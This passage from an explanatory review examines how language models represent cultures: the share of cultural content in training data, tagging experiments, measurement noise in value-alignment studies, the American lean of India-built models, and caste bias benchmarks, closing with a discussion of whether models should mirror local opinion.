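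The mix of subjects does not explain most of the drop after pre-training. If the instruction set had the same mix as the pre-training set, it would still be only about 26 percent cultural. Even within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls from 88 percent in pre-training to 49 percent in the instruction set. Part of this drop may come from the method, because the researchers tagged whole web pages but only the users' side of the later data, and a long web page has more room to mention a festival than a one-line request does.

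The comparison with real conversations avoids much of this problem because the researchers tagged only the users' messages there too. Cultural matters came up about twice as often in those messages as in the instruction set.

To check the tags, three people per language classified 100 prompts in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of written Chinese. Their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 (French) to 0.57 (Korean), where 1 is complete agreement. They mostly agreed much more on place. The instructions show why culture is harder to judge. They count a request to add up the cost of a wedding in rupees as cultural, but not a request for information about Mount Everest.

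Disagreement of this size is too small to explain the gap between 65 percent and less than 1 percent, but the difference between 12 and 18 percent could depend on who does the tagging. The figures may also overstate the relevant disagreement, because people had to choose among several kinds of cultural content, and two people who agreed that a prompt was cultural could still choose different kinds. Even so, a developer who selects training data with such tags builds one tagger's idea of culture into the model.

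### What more languages add

Sahu and colleagues also tracked how a data set changed as they added languages to it, starting with English and adding the others in order of size. The number of places in the data kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off. Translation did not help, because a request for a Thanksgiving menu is still about Thanksgiving when translated into Hindi. The Aya Dataset has a high cultural share because its makers asked speakers of many languages to write new prompts.

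The text in each language also covers some places much more than others. In the pre-training set, 74 percent of the Portuguese-language cultural examples with a known place concerned Brazil and 11 percent concerned Portugal. Among the Spanish-language ones, 32 percent concerned Spain and 13 percent concerned Mexico. A model trained on more Spanish text will therefore not learn equally about every Spanish-speaking country.

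A model can answer questions about a culture better in English than in the local language. Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, answered 31 percent of BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia correctly in English and 12 percent in the local language. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture, similarly concludes that a model's ability to handle a culture depends on knowledge of that culture and not only of its language. Extra reasoning did not reliably make up for missing facts.

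### Two experiments with cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues then tried to use their tags to improve a model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the instruction set into 66 other languages, giving 3.1 million examples. In the first experiment, they took Tiny Aya Global, a model already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further on the 15 percent of examples with cultural content.

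In the second experiment, the researchers took the version of the model that had only been through pre-training and trained it on all 3.1 million examples, once with the examples unchanged and once with the tags added between each request and its answer. They left out many tags at random so that the model would learn to supply them itself. For example, given a request for a formal email to a boss in Korea, the model might first generate tags for Korea and social norms. The table shows accuracy in percent.

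| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Change after cultural training | Base model trained without tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

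Training on the cultural examples alone barely helped with norms and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. The experiment tests filtering old data more than adding new data, because every example came from the same English prompts.

The tags did better, but the gain of 8 points applies only when the model answers immediately. When the models reasoned step by step, the one trained with tags scored 64.7 percent on norms, and the one trained without them scored 68.6 percent. The tags may work as a very short piece of reasoning, which is unnecessary when the model reasons at greater length. Each result also comes from a single run. The better bias score, 47.3 percent, was still far below Tiny Aya Global's.

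Neither method improved everyday knowledge. A tag can indicate that Korean customs are relevant to a request, but it cannot provide knowledge of customs the model never learned.

### Better Danish and Danish opinions

If models learned a culture along with its language, a model that improved in Danish should also give answers more like those of Danes. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models, all from 2024 or earlier.

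The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, such as abortion, and write their replies. They didn't mention a country, since real users seldom do, and treated the prompt's language as the clue. They then computed the share of imagined people who favoured each position and correlated these shares with the survey results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the positions had the same order of popularity in both, but the best scores were only about 0.4.

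Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched worse. The results were therefore mixed, although *The Culture Funnel* cites this work as finding no correlation between language ability and cultural fit.

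Models also sometimes leaned towards American values over local ones. Five of the six did so in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. This lean was not simply strongest in the languages with less training text.

The best predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered when asked again. Consistency matters because random variation limits how well a model's answers can correlate with any survey. If its repeated answers correlate with each other at r, the limit is about √r. With an r of 0.25, the correlation with a survey cannot be much above 0.5, even if the model's typical answers match the population perfectly. Some of the apparent cultural distance in such studies therefore comes from random variation in the models' answers.

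Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this noise in 12 models. For each model and question they computed

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the variation when they repeated the same prompt, σ_prompt is the variation when they reworded it, and σ_culture is the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, as far as the distance between some countries.

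This is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models by culture, but a weaker reason to doubt that models lean Western, because the formula compares models with one another and not with countries. If all models gave nearly the same American answers, σ_culture would be very small and the ratio would look poor. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map were on its self-expression side, including the four from China.

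### Models built for India

Several countries are funding their own language models, hoping these will fit their cultures better. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six general ones. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was.

The researchers also used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They scored each model by subtracting its similarity to American answers from its similarity to Indian ones, then dividing by the difference between the two countries. A score of 1 means fully Indian, and −1 means fully American. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model tested, scored −0.22, further towards the American end than the French model it was built on. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India, although two leaned slightly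 that way, by 4 and 7 percent, when the questions were in Hindi.

Developers usually build Indian models by training a general model further, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare versions from before and after this additional training. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about customs in each country.

| General model and the Indian model built on it | Questions about India, before and after | Questions about the US, before and after |
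|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Gajendra | 57%, 45% | 69%, 59% |
| Llama 2, Airavata | 57%, 52% | 69%, 70% |
| Gemma, Aryabhatta | 50%, 53% | 82%, 74% |
| Mistral 3.1, Sarvam-M | 81%, 79% | 92%, 87% |

These comparisons are more informative than the higher scores on American questions, which may be easier. But there were only 46 questions about India, so a drop of 2 points amounts to about one question. The drop was larger on the NormAd scenes set in India, where Sarvam-M got 35 percent right and its predecessor got 61 percent. One of Sarvam-M's wrong answers was that passing salt with the left hand is acceptable.

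In an experiment with 115 Indians, some participants wrote about a favourite food, festival or public figure using word suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or a person was not Indian in 92 percent of cases. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue. When the researchers told the model that the writer was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still wrote like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

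Agarwal and colleagues blame the data. The makers of at least three of the six models had machine-translated English instruction sets into Indian languages, and the native data they added was small compared with what the models had learned in pre-training. This probably explains much of the result but not all of it, because Krutrim-2 also leaned American even though it seems to have been pre-trained in India. The models tested were small or old by today's standards, so the study shows that this method of building a regional model failed but doesn't show that every regional model must fail.

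### Data made for the purpose

Results are better when the new data contain something the model had not already learned. Sahu and colleagues contrast their first experiment with two earlier studies that successfully adapted models using carefully chosen cultural examples. One of these, by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, used online communities' accounts of customs.

There is also some evidence that local pre-training helps. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked several small models 84 questions about French culture. CroissantLLM, a model oriented towards French, got 11 right, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general model of the same size, got 3. CroissantLLM had no instruction or preference training, so its knowledge must have come from pre-training. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and 11 out of 84 is a low score.

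Even good data may not be enough to teach a model a culture's values or manners. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, review studies in which training on survey answers only partly reduced models' Western bias. They also describe models that could state how two countries' values differ but did not adjust their advice accordingly. In the original NormAd study, the best model judged only about 82 percent of scenes correctly when the prompt stated the relevant norm, compared with about 95 percent for people. More facts would not have helped, because the prompt already supplied the norm.

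### Results for models from 2026

Stronger models have narrowed the gap in knowledge but not closed it. Chen and colleagues' main test has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. Of the 21 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68 percent fully correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 55 percent, and the weakest models 25 percent. The questions are harder than ordinary ones because the researchers reviewed those that existing models found easy and replaced some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers and may have favoured its own.

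Some models scored very differently across languages. On a measure that combines accuracy with willingness to answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69 in French, 17 in Thai and 11 in Chinese. Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason, because the model gave no definite answer to 39 percent of all questions and its predecessor had scored 44 in Chinese. Most other models answered even when they lacked the relevant knowledge, and when they reported more than 90 percent confidence, they were usually right only 20 to 50 percent of the time.

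Web search did not make up for what the models had not learned. It raised two models' scores by 4 or 5 points and did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so local text is hard to replace.

Newer models match a country's values much more closely when the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the survey. With no country named, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's true position on the map, farther than an answer at the centre of the map would have been (0.40). Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

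These models have therefore learned a good deal about national differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) also found signs of this in models' internal representations, which were similar for countries with similar survey answers, even after accounting for geographic distance. But this knowledge may not help a user in Bangkok who asks for advice without mentioning Thailand, which was also the country the models placed least accurately.

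The models' picture of each country was also out of date. It best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, depending on the model. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the change. Six other countries had turned back towards earlier values, and the models reproduced such a reversal in only four of 24 attempts. Adding more text from the past would not correct this unless developers also gave recent text more weight.

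### Countries and languages are not single cultures

All these tests treat a country or a language as one culture. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) rejects language as a proxy for culture because English speakers do not share a single set of values, and because one culture can use several languages, as in the Nordic countries.

Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without making them more local. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined what models treat as politically neutral across 16 languages and 14 topics. What the models treated as neutral changed with the language, but no language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or their order could reverse.

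Countries are hardly more uniform. Suppose 80 percent of a country's people rate a custom 9 out of 10 and the other 20 percent, who suffer from it, rate it 1. A model that answers with the average, 7.4, matches the country exactly on the cultural map, although nobody there gives that rating and it doesn't show that a minority objects.

### Caste

Caste in India is one such division. Castes are hereditary groups that people have traditionally ranked, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, formerly called untouchables, at the bottom. Discrimination by caste is illegal in India but persists in marriage, housing and work. People often infer caste from a surname.

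Bias tests written in the West usually leave out caste. BBQ covers age, religion, nationality, race, gender and several other categories, but not caste. The tags in *The Culture Funnel* raised BBQ scores by 6 points, but a model could improve on every part of the test and remain as prejudiced against Dalits as before. Similarly, the racial categories in face datasets cannot reveal errors that affect a group they leave out.

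*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) added caste to this kind of test. A typical question asks which of two people did something when the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that shows no preference for the stereotyped answer gets a bias score of 0. When the text hinted at caste through typical characteristics instead of naming it, models with downloadable weights averaged 0.60, their highest average for any category. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text contained the answer, the scores were between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models relied on stereotypes mainly when the answer was missing. As with African American English, a test that only names the group would miss part of the prejudice.

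Indian researchers have also built tests based on local social categories. *IndiCASA* (2025) covers caste alongside religion, gender, disability and social class. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) had models fill in blanks in sentences about Indian society. In that test, DeepSeek V3 named dominant castes such as Brahmins too often and Dalit communities such as the Valmiki too rarely. But some of the sentences are about history, and a model that names the warrior caste as India's old nobility may be describing the hierarchy without endorsing it.

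More Indian text would not necessarily reduce caste bias, because it contains caste prejudice as well as knowledge about caste. India was already the most common place in both the pre-training and the instruction data that Sahu and colleagues tagged. A developer who wants a model to know about caste without judging people by it needs examples that show the difference, and a test that includes caste.

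### Whether a model should mirror a population

Researchers who score a model by how closely its answers match survey responses assume that a closer match is better. One of Agarwal and colleagues' questions, which asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, shows the difficulty with this assumption.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
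| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| No answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

Sarvam-M fails here by the usual measure, which would rate an Indian model higher if it favoured military rule about half the time. Other survey questions are about whether homosexuality is justifiable, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) lists one on whether religious law should replace parties and elections. In many countries, a model that faithfully copied the majority's answers would express hostility to some of its users.

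There are still serious reasons for a model to mirror local opinion. A model that ignores it still reflects the opinions it got from its training data and developers, so it isn't neutral. Sarvam-M's nearly unanimous answers don't match American opinion either, since more than a third of Americans gave a milder answer or favoured military rule. On most matters, such as how to mourn or what to bring to a wedding, local views involve no prejudice, and a foreign default is simply wrong.

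Agarwal and colleagues mention three ways for a model to represent several views, all proposed earlier by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. The model can give each view as often as the population holds it. On military rule, it would then give about half of users an argument for it and the others an argument against, and neither group would learn that people disagree. Presenting the range of views in every answer avoids this, but someone must decide which views belong in the range. The model can also adopt the view a user asks for, which lets a landlord who believes in caste ask for advice that suits that belief.

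A better approach is to decide by task. If a Dalit student asks how people in a certain town treat Dalits, the model should report the prejudice accurately, because a kinder answer could put the student in danger. If an employer asks the same model to rank applicants, it should not apply that prejudice, however many people share it. Like the invented firm's hiring file, a survey that accurately records prejudice is good evidence about a society but a bad source of labels for decisions. Advice about manners falls between these two tasks, and a model can explain that some families would refuse to eat with a guest of another caste without recommending that anyone refuse.

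Someone still has to settle the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local universities and community organisations keep collections of cultural examples and decide how others may use them. This would take the decision away from foreign companies, but local institutions have their own hierarchies. If most contributors came from dominant castes, their idea of a harmless joke could become the Indian standard, much as a majority vote among annotators can discard the judgement of dialect speakers. To check for this, the institutions would have to record contributors' caste, which many would understandably prefer not to reveal.
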